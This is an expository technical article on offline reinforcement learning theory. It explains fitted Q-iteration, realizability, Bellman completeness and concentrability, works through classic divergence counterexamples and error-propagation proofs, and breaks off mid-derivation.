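# Why offline reinforcement learning needs coverage and Bellman completeness: concentrability, realizability and the history of the conditions

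## Learning a policy from a fixed dataset: the problem and its assumptions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. After each action, the situation changes and the program receives a reward. The aim is to find a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Most reinforcement learning is online, meaning that the program tries out its own decisions and learns from the results. In offline reinforcement learning, which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program must learn a rule using only a fixed record of past decisions, usually someone else's, and their consequences.

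Medicine is the usual motivating example. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no hospital would let a partly trained program experiment on patients, but treatment histories already record what physicians did and how patients fared. Dialogue systems raise a milder version of the problem, because every trial conversation takes up a person's time.

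A fixed dataset may contain little about the actions that a better policy would take, and it records only the immediate result of each action, whereas the learner needs to know the long-run result. Theorists therefore assume that the data cover the relevant situations and actions, and that the learner's set of candidate functions is rich enough to express long-run results. Researchers have long asked which of these assumptions are necessary for a guarantee. Most earlier work asked this about particular algorithms, but Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, asked it about all possible algorithms. The definitions below mostly follow theirs.

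### States, actions and long-run value

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s'|s,a) that gives the probability of each next state s', a reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

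The return of a policy is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so later rewards count for less. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). This number is also called the effective horizon, because it is roughly how many steps matter. When γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10. A reward ten steps away then keeps about 35% of its weight, and all rewards after the fiftieth step together add at most about half a percent of the largest possible return.

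Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. Q*(s,a) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve after taking a in s. Given Q*, we can get an optimal policy by choosing an action with the highest Q* value in each state. Such a policy is called greedy with respect to Q*.

A simple example has one state and two actions, left and right. Going right gives a reward of 1, going left gives 0, the state never changes, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Going right forever gives a discounted return of 10, so Q*(right) = 10. Going left once and then right forever gives 0.9 × 10, so Q*(left) = 9. A candidate value function is a pair of numbers (Q(left), Q(right)), and Q* is (9, 10).

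The Bellman operator T turns any candidate f into a new function by looking one step ahead:

(Tf)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[max over a' of f(s',a')],

where E averages over the next state s'. In the one-state problem, T maps a pair whose larger entry is m to the pair (0.9m, 1 + 0.9m). It maps (9, 10) to itself, and Q* is the only function with that property. The difference f − Tf, the Bellman error, is therefore zero everywhere only for Q*. Repeated application of T also leads to Q* from any starting point, because each application shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. From (0, 0) the sequence runs (0, 1), (0.9, 1.9), (1.71, 2.71), and after fifty rounds it is within about 0.05 of (9, 10).

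Computing Tf takes knowledge of the rewards and transition probabilities. An offline learner has only samples of them.

### The dataset and fitted Q-iteration

The usual protocol assumes a dataset of n independent tuples (s, a, r, s'). Each pair (s, a) is drawn from a fixed data distribution μ, and the MDP then generates the reward and the next state. Independence is a simplification, as Jiang and Xie (2025) acknowledge in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, because real logs consist of whole trajectories, in which neighbouring tuples depend on each other. The distribution μ also doesn't have to be one that some policy would produce by acting in the MDP. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes datasets with an unrestricted μ from those collected by running a policy from start to finish, and some later results depend on this distinction.

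Besides the data, the learner has a function class F, the set of candidate value functions it may choose from. In practice, F might be every function that a neural network of a given architecture can compute. Theorists often assume that F is finite but very large, and their bounds then depend on its size only through ln|F|.

The algorithm at the centre of this literature is fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which got its name from Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces each application of T by a regression:

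1. Start with a function f₀, for instance zero everywhere.
2. In round k, compute for every tuple the target r + γ · max over a' of f_{k−1}(s',a').
3. Let f_k be the function in F with the smallest average squared difference between f(s,a) and the target.
4. After a set number of rounds, output the greedy policy of the last function.

In the first round the targets are just the rewards, so f₁ estimates the value of a one-step problem. Each later round lengthens the horizon by one step. Least-squares regression is suitable here because it estimates a conditional average, and the average of the target given (s, a) is (Tf_{k−1})(s,a). If the regressions were perfect, FQI would reproduce the sequence that converges to Q*.

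Ernst and colleagues choose the number of rounds N from the bound 2γ^N·B/(1−γ)², where B is the largest reward. This bound limits the loss from stopping early when the regressions are exact. In the one-state problem, it falls below 0.1 after 73 rounds. Another option is to stop when successive functions barely differ, but they warn that with some regression methods the sequence never converges. A variant called fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates Q^π for one given policy, using the policy's own action in place of the maximum. Chen and Jiang describe DQN, the neural-network algorithm known for learning Atari games, as an incremental version of FQI when it runs on old data and updates its targets slowly.

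### Why the recipe of supervised learning falls short

Supervised learning needs only a rich enough class of classifiers. Take the task of telling whether a picture contains a cat. Every training picture is labeled, so the fraction a classifier gets wrong directly estimates its error rate. With 10,000 independent pictures, Hoeffding's inequality puts this fraction within 1.4 percentage points of the true error rate with 95% confidence. For a million classifiers simultaneously, the margin widens only to 3 points, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. The classifier with the fewest mistakes is therefore nearly the best in the class, and if the class contains a perfect classifier, the one chosen is close to perfect.

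That argument assumes that the training and test distributions are the same. In offline reinforcement learning this assumption does not hold by design, because a policy must act differently from the behavior recorded in the data to improve on it. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that nobody took.

The argument also relies on labels, but no tuple contains the value Q*(s,a). FQI builds its targets from the previous guess instead. Searching F for the function that minimizes the average squared gap between f(s,a) and r + γ · max f(s',a') would avoid using a previous guess, but it can favor a wrong function. Chen and Jiang show that this average converges to the squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of f's value at the next state. Suppose an action with no immediate reward leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a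 state worth 10, and γ = 0.9. The correct value of the action is 4.5, but each sampled target is 0 or 9, so the correct function has a squared gap of 20.25 on every sample. A wrong function that gives both next states the same value avoids this variance penalty. In ordinary regression, as Jiang and Xie explain, noise adds the same amount to every candidate's loss and so cannot change which candidate has the lowest loss.

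Drawing two independent next states from the same (s, a) would remove the extra term, but this requires a simulator that can be reset to a chosen state, and patient records contain only one outcome per decision.

### Conditions on the function class

Realizability means that F contains the function the learner is trying to estimate, usually Q*. A stronger version, all-policy realizability, requires F to contain Q^π for every policy π.

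Bellman completeness requires F to contain Tf for every f in F, not just one particular function. The reason is step 3 of FQI, where the correct answer to the regression in round k is Tf_{k−1}. Since f_{k−1} depends on the data and could be almost any member of F, the safe assumption is that F contains Tf for all of them. Some algorithms use a second class G for the regression answers, and completeness then requires Tf to lie in G for every f in F. When the condition holds only approximately, the violation is measured by the inherent Bellman error, which is the largest distance, over all f in F, between Tf and the nearest member of the class used for the regression.

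A finite complete class contains Q*. Applying T repeatedly to any function in the class produces a sequence that stays in the class and converges to Q*. Because the class is finite, the sequence eventually reaches Q*. If completeness only requires T to map the class into a separate class G, it no longer implies realizability, which must then be assumed separately.

Adding functions to F cannot break realizability, because Q* stays in the class, but it can break completeness. In the one-state problem, the class containing only Q* = (9, 10) is realizable, and it is complete because T leaves Q* unchanged. If we add the zero function (0, 0), the class is no longer complete, because T maps (0, 0) to (0, 1), which is not in the class.

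If FQI starts from the zero function, its regression targets are 0 for left and 1 for right. The zero function fits these targets far better than (9, 10) does, so the regression returns the zero function in this round and every later one. FQI therefore never learns that right is better, even though the class contains Q*, and no amount of data changes this. Adding (0, 1) does not make the class complete, because T maps (0, 1) to (0.9, 1.9), which would also have to be added, and so on without end. No finite class that contains the zero function is complete in this problem.

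The class of all functions is trivially complete, but in a large state space the learner must then estimate every state and action separately. A medium-sized class can therefore be worse than both a smaller and a larger one. Jiang and Xie conclude that a bigger model, the standard remedy for a poor fit in supervised learning, is not guaranteed to help here, which is one reason why choosing a model offline is hard. Levine and colleagues mention evidence that Q-learning with very large networks tends to converge in practice. That would make sense if such networks come close to the class of all functions, though Q-learning can converge and still give poor values for actions that rarely appear in the data. With two classes, enlarging F can break completeness, while enlarging G preserves it but increases ln|G|.

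### The concentrability coefficient

Coverage compares what policies do with what the data contain. Call a distribution ν over state-action pairs admissible if some policy produces it at some time step. The concentrability coefficient C is the smallest number such that

ν(s,a) / μ(s,a) ≤ C for every admissible ν and every pair (s,a).

Chen and Jiang spell concentrability "concentratability". The definition ranges over all policies, so a finite C means all-policy coverage. Partial coverage requires a bounded ratio for only one good policy, usually the optimal one.

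In the one-state problem, suppose the action is "right" in 10% of the data and "left" in the rest. The policy that always goes right takes that action with probability 1, so its coefficient is C = 1/0.1 = 10. The policy that always goes left has a coefficient of 1/0.9, or about 1.1. No policy can give an action more than probability 1, so the coefficient over all policies is also 10. It would fall to 2 if the data were split evenly between the actions, and it would be infinite if the data never included "right".

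With coefficient C, an estimate's mean squared error under the policy is at most C times its mean squared error under μ. For example, if an estimate is exact for left and off by 1 for right, its mean squared error is 0.1 on the data and 1 under the policy that always goes right. This tenfold increase is the largest that C = 10 allows.

With many states, C can be too large to be useful even when the data seem to have good coverage. If the data are distributed uniformly over all states and actions, C may be as large as the number of state-action pairs. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. Chen and Jiang therefore say that the real assumption is a manageable C. A finite C may still be useless, because the number of samples in their error bounds grows in proportion to it.

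### Weighting whole trajectories

Importance sampling can estimate a policy's value without a function class for values. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) applied this older statistical technique to estimating the value of a policy π from trajectories generated by a different policy b. The method multiplies each trajectory's total reward by a weight, the product of π(a|s)/b(a|s) over all its steps, and averages the results. The weight equals the trajectory's probability under π divided by its probability under b, because the unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. The estimate is correct on average as long as b gives some probability to every action that π might take.

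This restores the supervised recipe of estimating the return of every policy in a set and keeping the best, without requiring realizability or completeness of a value class. The method also does not need the Markov property, as Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) stress in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, so it still works when the state description leaves out something important.

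Because a trajectory's weight is a product of ratios, it can reach c^H over H steps if each ratio can be as large as c. The guarantee that Jiang and Xie derive therefore needs a number of trajectories proportional to c^H. In the one-state problem with 10% right, if H = 10 and the policy always goes right, only a trajectory with ten rights in a row has a non-zero weight. That weight is ten billion, and about one trajectory in ten billion has it. Yet 10,000 single tuples contain about a thousand examples of going right, which is ample for learning what the action does. Jiang and Xie use a similar one-state problem, with evenly random data, to argue that the exponential data requirement comes from the method rather than the task.

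A reward cannot depend on later actions, so Precup and colleagues also proposed weighting each reward only by the ratios up to its own time step. Guo and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the mean squared error of this version is still of order 2^H, and that a further version, which divides by the sum of the weights, can need on the order of 2^H trajectories to cut its error by a constant. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the basic estimator always grows exponentially with the horizon. Replacing the product of ratios with the ratio of state-action probabilities under the two policies can reduce the variance to order H², but the paper's analysis assumes these density ratios are known. A learner has to estimate them, which in a large state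 space again requires a function class and assumptions about it.

Weighting whole trajectories is still sensible for one-step problems, such as choosing which article to recommend. It is also sensible for policies close to the one that collected the data, because if no ratio exceeds 1 + 1/H, the product over H steps stays below 2.72.

The drop from ten billion to ten in the example also depends on all trajectories passing through the same state, so that tuples from different trajectories can be combined. Suppose the problem were instead a corridor of ten cells in which going left ends the episode, with data collected by the same 10% policy. On average, one episode in a billion would reach the last cell and one in ten billion would go right there, and the concentrability coefficient itself would exceed ten billion. Value functions improve on trajectory weighting only when the dynamics allow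 a reasonable dataset to cover the states and actions that policies visit.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Arguments for or against these conditions differ in how much they prove. The weakest kind shows only that a particular algorithm fails. In examples from the 1990s, methods like FQI diverge even though the class contains the correct function. Such an example refutes a guarantee for that method, but another method might still succeed on the same data. For instance, in the stalled run with the classes above, a learner that checked which of (0, 0) and (9, 10) has zero Bellman error would choose correctly after seeing each action once.

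A sufficiency proof, or upper bound, shows that a particular algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every MDP that meets certain conditions, given enough data points. That number of data points is the sample complexity. The proof does not show that the conditions are necessary, since a better algorithm or a tighter proof might work without one of them. The same is true of proofs that replace one condition with another.

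Showing that a condition is necessary requires an information-theoretic lower bound. The proof constructs a family of MDPs that all satisfy the stated conditions and shows that every algorithm, even with unlimited computing power, fails on some member of the family unless it has more than a certain number of samples. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gives a recent example with a class of only four functions. Realizability, completeness and coverage of the optimal policy all hold, yet the required number of samples can grow with the square root of the number of states. Such a result proves that the stated conditions do not suffice in general, but it concerns the worst case, and the hard family may not resemble anything that occurs in practice. Chen and Jiang also point out that a proof that realizability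 alone is too weak would show that some further condition is needed, but not that this condition must be completeness.

Experiments can show how often problems occur in trained systems and how bad they are, which worst-case proofs do not. For instance, Guo and colleagues found that in a simulated taxi problem on a five-by-five grid, policies built from blocks of several steps had estimation errors about ten times smaller than step-by-step policies. This is consistent with their theorem that the exponent is the number of decisions. In large problems, however, experiments can rarely attribute a failure to a particular condition, because the experimenter does not know Q*, cannot compute C over all policies, and has no practical way to check whether a neural network's function class is complete.

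## Counterexamples: algorithms that fail although the right answer is available

In the early 1990s, researchers combined dynamic programming, which applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, with neural networks and other approximations of the value function. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program played at a world-class level, but other attempts failed, and hardly anyone could prove in advance whether a given attempt would work. Several researchers then found failures in problems small enough to work through by hand.

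### Two states and one weight

The best-known example comes from *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996). It has two states and no decisions. State 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads back to itself, and every reward is zero, so both states have a true value of 0. The function class is linear, with one adjustable weight w and features 1 and 2, so it gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w. Setting w = 0 gives the correct values.

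Suppose half the data come from each state, and FQE starts from some weight w₀. Both states lead to state 2, so in round k+1 the regression target is 2γw_k in both. Least squares picks the w that minimizes

(w − 2γw_k)² + (2w − 2γw_k)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives 5w = 6γw_k, and therefore

w_{k+1} = (6γ/5) · w_k.

If γ is greater than 5/6, the weight grows without limit from any starting point except zero. At γ = 0.95, each round multiplies the weight by 1.14, so it grows about fourteenfold in 20 rounds and almost 500,000-fold in 100.

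One round at γ = 0.95 shows why w grows. If w = 1, the states have values 1 and 2. The Bellman operator maps both to 1.9, which brings the larger value closer to the truth. But the class cannot give both states the value 1.9, so the regression chooses w = 1.14, which gives values of 1.14 and 2.28. The first is too low and the second too high, but only state 2's value affects the next round's targets. Discounting lowers that value by 5%, from 2 to 1.9, and the regression then raises it by 20%, to 2.28.

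Realizability holds because w = 0 is in the class. Coverage is also good, since each state has half the data and the concentrability coefficient is therefore at most 2. Completeness fails at every w other than 0, because Tf gives the two states equal values and the class can do that only when both are zero. The dataset is effectively infinite and the regressions are exact so, as Jiang and Xie emphasize, neither a shortage of data nor imperfect optimization contributes to the failure.

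The distance from Tf to the class grows in proportion to w, so the inherent Bellman error is unbounded. According to *Limiting Extrapolation in Linear Approximate Value Iteration*, which draws on an analysis by Munos and Szepesvári, methods of this kind may diverge when this error is unbounded. Capping the weight would prevent divergence but would not give the right answer. If w may not exceed 10, a positive starting weight climbs to 10 and stays there.

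Starting at w = 0 avoids the problem only because the rewards are exactly zero. If they were random with mean zero, the first regression would almost certainly move w slightly away from 0, and it would grow from there.

The error can also lead to a poor policy. Suppose a new start state offers two actions, stopping with a reward of 1 or entering state 1 with no reward, and each action has its own weight. The class is still realizable. With γ = 0.95 and w₀ = 1, the estimated value of entering is 0.95 after one round and 1.08 after two. From then on the greedy policy enters state 1 and earns 0 instead of 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that examples with several actions can produce poor policies this way. Fairbank and Alonso, in *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation*, later constructed examples that diverge even though the policy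 is always greedy with respect to the current values.

Whether FQE converges also depends on the proportion of data from each state, and the concentrability coefficient does not capture this dependence. If a fraction p of the data comes from state 1, the growth factor becomes 2γ(2 − p)/(4 − 3p). A process that starts in state 1 with γ = 0.95 spends 5% of its discounted time there and 95% in state 2. With data in those proportions, the factor is about 0.96 and FQE converges to the correct answer. The coefficient is 20, because the process is certain to be in state 1 at the first step and only 5% of the data come from there. The dataset on which FQE diverges has a coefficient one-tenth as large, which by this measure means better coverage.

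### Baird's seven states

Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample concerns temporal-difference (TD) learning. In each round, TD learning moves the weights a small step toward the current targets and then recomputes the targets, rather than solving a full regression.

In its usual form, the example has seven states and two actions. The first action leads to the seventh state, and the second leads to one of the first six states at random. The data come from a policy that chooses the first action with probability 1/7, which spreads the data evenly over the states. The policy under evaluation always chooses the first action. All rewards are zero and γ = 0.99. The estimated value is 2wᵢ + w₈ for each state i from 1 to 6, and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh state.

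Suppose w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six states then have the value 3 and the seventh has the value 12, so the target everywhere is 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. Each of the first six states is 8.88 below its target, and the seventh is only 0.12 above. The six upward corrections outweigh the downward one, so the shared weight w₈ rises. This raises the seventh state's value twice as fast as the others, which moves the target further from the first six values. The weights diverge for every positive step size, even when exact expectations replace the samples.

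Both coverage and completeness hold in Baird's example. Every state-action pair makes up at least 1/49 of the data, so the concentrability coefficient is at most 49. With eight weights for seven states, the class contains every possible value function. FQE would converge on this problem because each regression could fit its targets exactly. The example shows that a method that takes only one small step toward each regression's solution can diverge even when the class is complete. It is not evidence that FQE needs completeness.

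TD learning converges here if the updates follow the distribution of states that the evaluated policy visits. When an update raises a state's value because the estimate for its successor is high, the successor is updated next, which corrects the estimate if it was too high. An offline learner cannot ensure that its updates follow this distribution, because it has to learn from the data it is given.

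### Averaging and extrapolating

*Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (Gordon, 1995) explained such failures by the fitting step's ability to enlarge differences between value functions. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest difference between two functions to at most γ times its size, so the iteration converges if the fitting step never enlarges that difference. The guarantee is lost if the fitting step can enlarge it by a factor of more than 1/γ.

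Ordinary linear regression can increase the largest difference between two functions. Fitting a straight line to the values 0, 1 and 1 at the points 0, 1 and 2 gives 1/6, 2/3 and 7/6. Fitting a line to all zeros gives zeros, so the largest difference between the two functions grows from 1 to 7/6. Chen and Jiang, citing Gordon, add that FQI can oscillate, because in some problems a round of the algorithm changes every function in the class.

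Gordon proved convergence for a wide class of methods that includes k-nearest-neighbor, which estimates a value by averaging the values at the closest stored points. An average cannot exceed the largest number being averaged. Gordon also showed that the approximate algorithm is an exact algorithm for a different environment. For an averaging method, one can picture that environment as an MDP in which each transition ends with a random jump to a stored point, and the averaging weights are the jump probabilities.

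Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a related result for state aggregation, which divides the states into groups and gives each group a single value. Their algorithm converges, and its error is at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest spread of true optimal values within any group. If the optimal values are constant within each group, the error is zero, so realizability is enough without completeness, although only for this special kind of class.

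The guarantee is weak outside the exact case. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy tested their method on Tetris with γ = 0.9999, which makes the factor 10,000. They call the dependence on γ "a severe weakness" but expect real applications to rarely come near the worst case. They also show an example that attains the bound, so a better proof could not remove the factor.

Averaging methods exclude most linear classes and neural networks. *Convergent Fitted Value Iteration with Linear Function Approximation* proposes keeping a linear class but constraining the regression so that it cannot enlarge the largest difference. This permits a richer set of approximators than averaging does. In the two-state example, one such regression fits state 2 exactly and ignores state 1, so the growth factor is γ and w converges to 0.

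However, convergence does not guarantee a good approximation. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe an earlier example by Dimitri Bertsekas in which the weights converge to values far from the best approximation in the class.

### A loss that prefers wrong values

FQE and TD learning both chase targets that depend on their own previous guess. One alternative, as mentioned earlier, is to minimize the naive squared loss, which uses the same f for the current state and the next. For a given state s, this loss equals the squared Bellman error plus a variance term that depends on f:

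E[(f(s) − r − γf(s'))²] = (f(s) − Tf(s))² + γ² · Var[f(s')].

Suppose state s leads to x or y with equal chance and no reward. State x then pays 1 and state y pays 0, and the episode ends. There is no discounting, and the data cover the three states evenly. The true values are 0.5 for s, 1 for x and 0 for y. Compare them with a wrong function that gives 0.5 to s, 0.75 to x and 0.25 to y:

| Summed over the three states | True values | Wrong values |
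|---|---|---|
| Squared Bellman error | 0 | 0.125 |
| Variance term | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Naive squared loss | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The wrong function has the lower loss because moving its values at x and y closer together reduces the variance of the next state's value after s. The minimum over all functions is about 0.167, at 5/6 for x and 1/6 for y. More data make the estimate of this loss more precise but do not change its minimizer. The failure occurs even if the class contains every function on the three states, and therefore satisfies both realizability and completeness. It does not occur if transitions are deterministic, because the variance term is then zero.

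Jiang and Xie credit Baird with identifying the difficulty and proposing a remedy called double sampling, which draws two independent next states from s, computes a gap with each, and multiplies the two gaps instead of squaring one. For the true values, the four equally likely pairs of next states give products of 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 and 0.25, which average to zero, as the squared Bellman error should. Chen and Jiang note that realizability can be the only condition needed on the function class when an algorithm can sample repeatedly from the same state.

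In a small problem, s occurs many times in the dataset, so the second sample can come from the data. In a large state space, a typical state occurs once or never, so double sampling needs a resettable simulator. The algorithm can instead use a second function class to estimate the variance term and subtract it, but this class must contain Tf for every candidate f, so completeness is required again.

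Bellman error can be misleading even when it is measured accurately. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that it is a bad proxy for the accuracy of a value function, partly because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation cancel. For instance, if a function overestimates every value by 10 and γ = 0.99, its Bellman error is only 0.1 everywhere.

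### Two processes that produce the same data

In their reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto prove a stronger negative result about the Bellman error. They consider a learner that sees only each state's features, not its identity. They construct two processes that look identical to this learner but in which the same value function has different Bellman errors.

The first process has two states, A and B. From A it moves to B with reward 0. From B it either stays, with reward −1, or returns to A, with reward 1, each with probability one half. The second process has three states, A, B and B′, and B and B′ have the same features. From A it moves to B or B′ with equal probability and reward 0. From B it always returns to A with reward 1. From B′ it moves to B or stays at B′ with equal probability, and the reward is −1 in both cases.

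In both processes, the learner sees an A, then a run of apparent Bs, then another A. A run of length k has probability 2⁻ᵏ in either process, and the rewards follow the same pattern, so no amount of data can distinguish the two.

The function that is zero everywhere has zero Bellman error in the first process, because the rewards of 1 and −1 from B average to zero. In the second, the expected reward is 1 in B and −1 in B′, so the function's squared Bellman error is 1 in each of these states and averages 2/3 over all three states. The zero function minimizes the Bellman error in the first process, but the minimizer in the second gives A a value close to −1/2 when γ is close to 1. Double sampling from the data would not help, because two tuples with the features of B may come from different states.

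Every algorithm that sees only features fails on this construction. But as Chen and Jiang point out, the function class in the construction is not realizable, because it forces states B and B′ to share one value when their true values differ. The result therefore leaves open whether a learner with a realizable class could find the true value function from features alone.

### What another algorithm could do with the same data

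In the two main examples, FQE and minimizing the naive squared loss each succeed where the other fails. Transitions in the two-state example are deterministic, so the naive loss has no variance term. At γ = 0.95 its sum over the two states is 0.82w², and minimizing it gives the correct answer, w = 0, while FQE diverges. In the example with x and y, FQE with a class of all functions finds the values of x and y in its first round and the value of s in its second, while minimizing the naive loss gives wrong values.

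A learner that can identify the states can use an even simpler method, which is to count the transitions, estimate the rewards and probabilities, and solve the resulting model. This works for the two-state chain, for Baird's seven states and for x and y, because each problem has at most seven states and the data cover them all.

Chen and Jiang therefore classify the divergence results of the 1990s as specific to particular algorithms. Showing that coverage and realizability are not enough for any algorithm would require problems with too many states to learn one by one.

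## Proofs that coverage and completeness are enough

FQI belongs to a family of methods called approximate value iteration, which apply the Bellman operator repeatedly with some error in each round. A guarantee for such a method has to limit both the size of these errors and the harm they do to the final policy. The analyses of the 1990s measured an error by its largest value over all states. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, gives the standard result of this kind. If every round comes within e of the correct Bellman update in every state, then in the long run the greedy policies lose at most

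2γe/(1−γ)²

compared with the optimal policy. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front of e is 180. With rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 10, and an error of 0.01 per round allows a loss of 1.8.

However, regression does not control the largest error. Least squares minimizes the average squared error, which can be small even when the error in a rare state is large. Suppose a function is exact in all but one of a million equally common states and off by 10 in that one. Its root mean squared error is only 0.01, but its largest error is 10. With an error of 10, the formula's bound on the loss is 1,800, far more than any policy could lose.

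### From the largest error to the average error

Munos therefore derived bounds in terms of average errors, as he had in 2003 for approximate policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. He first bounded the loss from each starting state separately. That loss is at most a discounted sum of the regression errors at the states that certain policies visit from there, namely the optimal policy and combinations of the greedy policies from successive rounds. Replacing every error in the sum with the largest one gives the old bound. If the errors are averaged instead, a state with a large error affects the bound only in proportion to how often these policies visit it.

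Regression controls the average error under the data distribution μ, so the proofs also require a limit on how much more often the policies visit a state than it appears under μ. The concentrability coefficient came from this requirement, and Chen and Jiang trace its first definition to the 2003 paper.

The earliest version, push-forward concentrability, was strict. It required the probability of every transition to be at most C times the probability that μ gives to the next state. Noisy dynamics can satisfy this, as in the example from *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (Szepesvári and Munos, 2005) of deciding when to replace a car or machine as its use accumulates. Each step adds an exponentially distributed amount to the usage reading, so no next reading is overwhelmingly likely. If each step adds 2 units on average and the data are spread evenly over readings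 from 0 to 10, the density of the next reading is at most 0.5 and the density of the data is 0.1, so C = 5 within that range.

This definition makes C large for deterministic dynamics. In a chain of N states where each action moves one step left or right with certainty, every transition has probability 1. Evenly spread data give each state probability 1/N, so C = N. Munos uses a chain walk to show that a second coefficient, based on where policies end up rather than on single transitions, can stay small however long the chain is.

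Szepesvári and Munos define this kind of coefficient step by step. Let c(m) be the largest ratio between the probability of being in a state after m steps, under any sequence of m policies, and the probability that μ gives to that state. The overall coefficient is the discounted sum

C = (1−γ)² · Σ m·γ^(m−1)·c(m), with m running from 1 to infinity.

The weights add up to 1, so C is a weighted average of the per-step coefficients. The factor m appears because an error can travel m steps in m different ways, depending on how many of the steps come from later rounds of the algorithm and how many from the final policy. If c(m) grows faster than (1/γ)^m, the sum is infinite.

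Suppose the starting state on the chain is also uniformly distributed. A policy can steer toward one state, but the probability of being there after m steps is at most (2m+1)/N, because only starting states within m steps can reach it in time. So c(m) is at most 2m+1, and at γ = 0.9 the weighted average is at most 39, even if the chain has a million states.

In 2010, Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári refined the measure again in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*. In their bounds, the loss depends on the average squared density ratio instead of the maximum ratio. Suppose a policy spends 10% of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, and otherwise behaves much like the data. The maximum ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio is about 10.8, because the high ratio applies to only 0.1% of the data.

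### How completeness entered the theory

Szepesvári and Munos's algorithm learns from a simulator rather than a fixed dataset. It draws states from μ, tries every action several times in each state, and fits a function to the resulting estimates of the Bellman update. Their theorem also requires the function class to contain a good approximation of Tf for every f in the class. Later papers call the largest such approximation error the inherent Bellman error.

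To guarantee a root mean squared loss below ε, the theorem requires an inherent Bellman error of at most (1−γ)²ε/(4√C). With γ = 0.9, C = 10 and ε = 1, the limit is about 0.0008, while values can be as large as 10. Szepesvári and Munos show that one way to meet this limit is to use a large enough class from a family that can approximate any smooth function. If T turns every candidate into a smooth function, such a class contains a close match for each Tf. Enlarging the class helps in this case because the classes approach one that is complete.

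This setting was easier than offline learning in two ways. The learner uses the simulator to try every action in each sampled state, so μ has to cover only states, whereas an offline dataset must also cover actions. The learner can also draw many next states from the same state-action pair, which reduces the noise in each regression target. In 2008 Antos, Szepesvári and Munos removed both advantages by analyzing a learner that has only a single recorded trajectory. Jiang and Xie credit them with the idea of estimating the variance term in the naive squared loss and subtracting it, which led to the minimax algorithm described below.

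Every round usually uses the same dataset, so f_{k−1} depends on the data used in round k. The regression target in round k therefore depends on that data too, whereas ordinary regression assumes a target chosen in advance. Szepesvári and Munos treat fresh and reused samples separately. With reused samples, the regression guarantee must hold for every possible f_{k−1} at once.

### From regression error to policy loss

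Chen and Jiang give a simplified version of the full argument for FQI, assuming a finite class and independent tuples. Let ‖g‖_ν denote the root mean square of a function g under a distribution ν. The proof starts with the error of one regression on the data, ‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_μ, and ends with the loss of the greedy policy.

**Regression recovers the Bellman update.** The average regression target for each state-action pair is Tf_{k−1}. With unlimited data, a candidate g therefore has a squared loss that exceeds the loss of Tf_{k−1} by exactly ‖g − Tf_{k−1}‖²_μ. Completeness puts Tf_{k−1} in the class, so the function that FQI selects must fit the sample at least as well as Tf_{k−1} does. With probability at least 1−δ, this gives

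‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖²_μ ≤ (56/3) · V² · ln(|F|²/δ) / n

in every round, where V = 1/(1−γ) is the largest possible return. The square on |F| accounts for the reuse of data, since the inequality has to hold for every pair of a previous function and a new one.

Without completeness, the regression can only approach the function in the class closest to Tf_{k−1}, and the squared distance between the two stays in the bound however large n becomes. Jamieson, in *Linear Function Approximation*, calls this misspecification and notes that it compounds from one stage of the decision problem to the next.

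**Coverage carries the error to other distributions.** A small error under μ is useful only if it stays small where policies go. For every admissible distribution ν, the definition of C gives

‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_μ.

If the error on the data is 0.001 and C = 10, the error under any policy at any time step is at most about 0.0032.

**Errors add up over the rounds.** Since Q* = TQ*, the distance from f_k to Q* has two parts: the new regression error, and the effect of applying T to f_{k−1} instead of Q*. The second part concerns the next state, and the discount shrinks it:

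‖f_k − Q*‖_ν ≤ √C · ‖f_k − Tf_{k−1}‖_μ + γ · ‖f_{k−1} − Q*‖_ν′.

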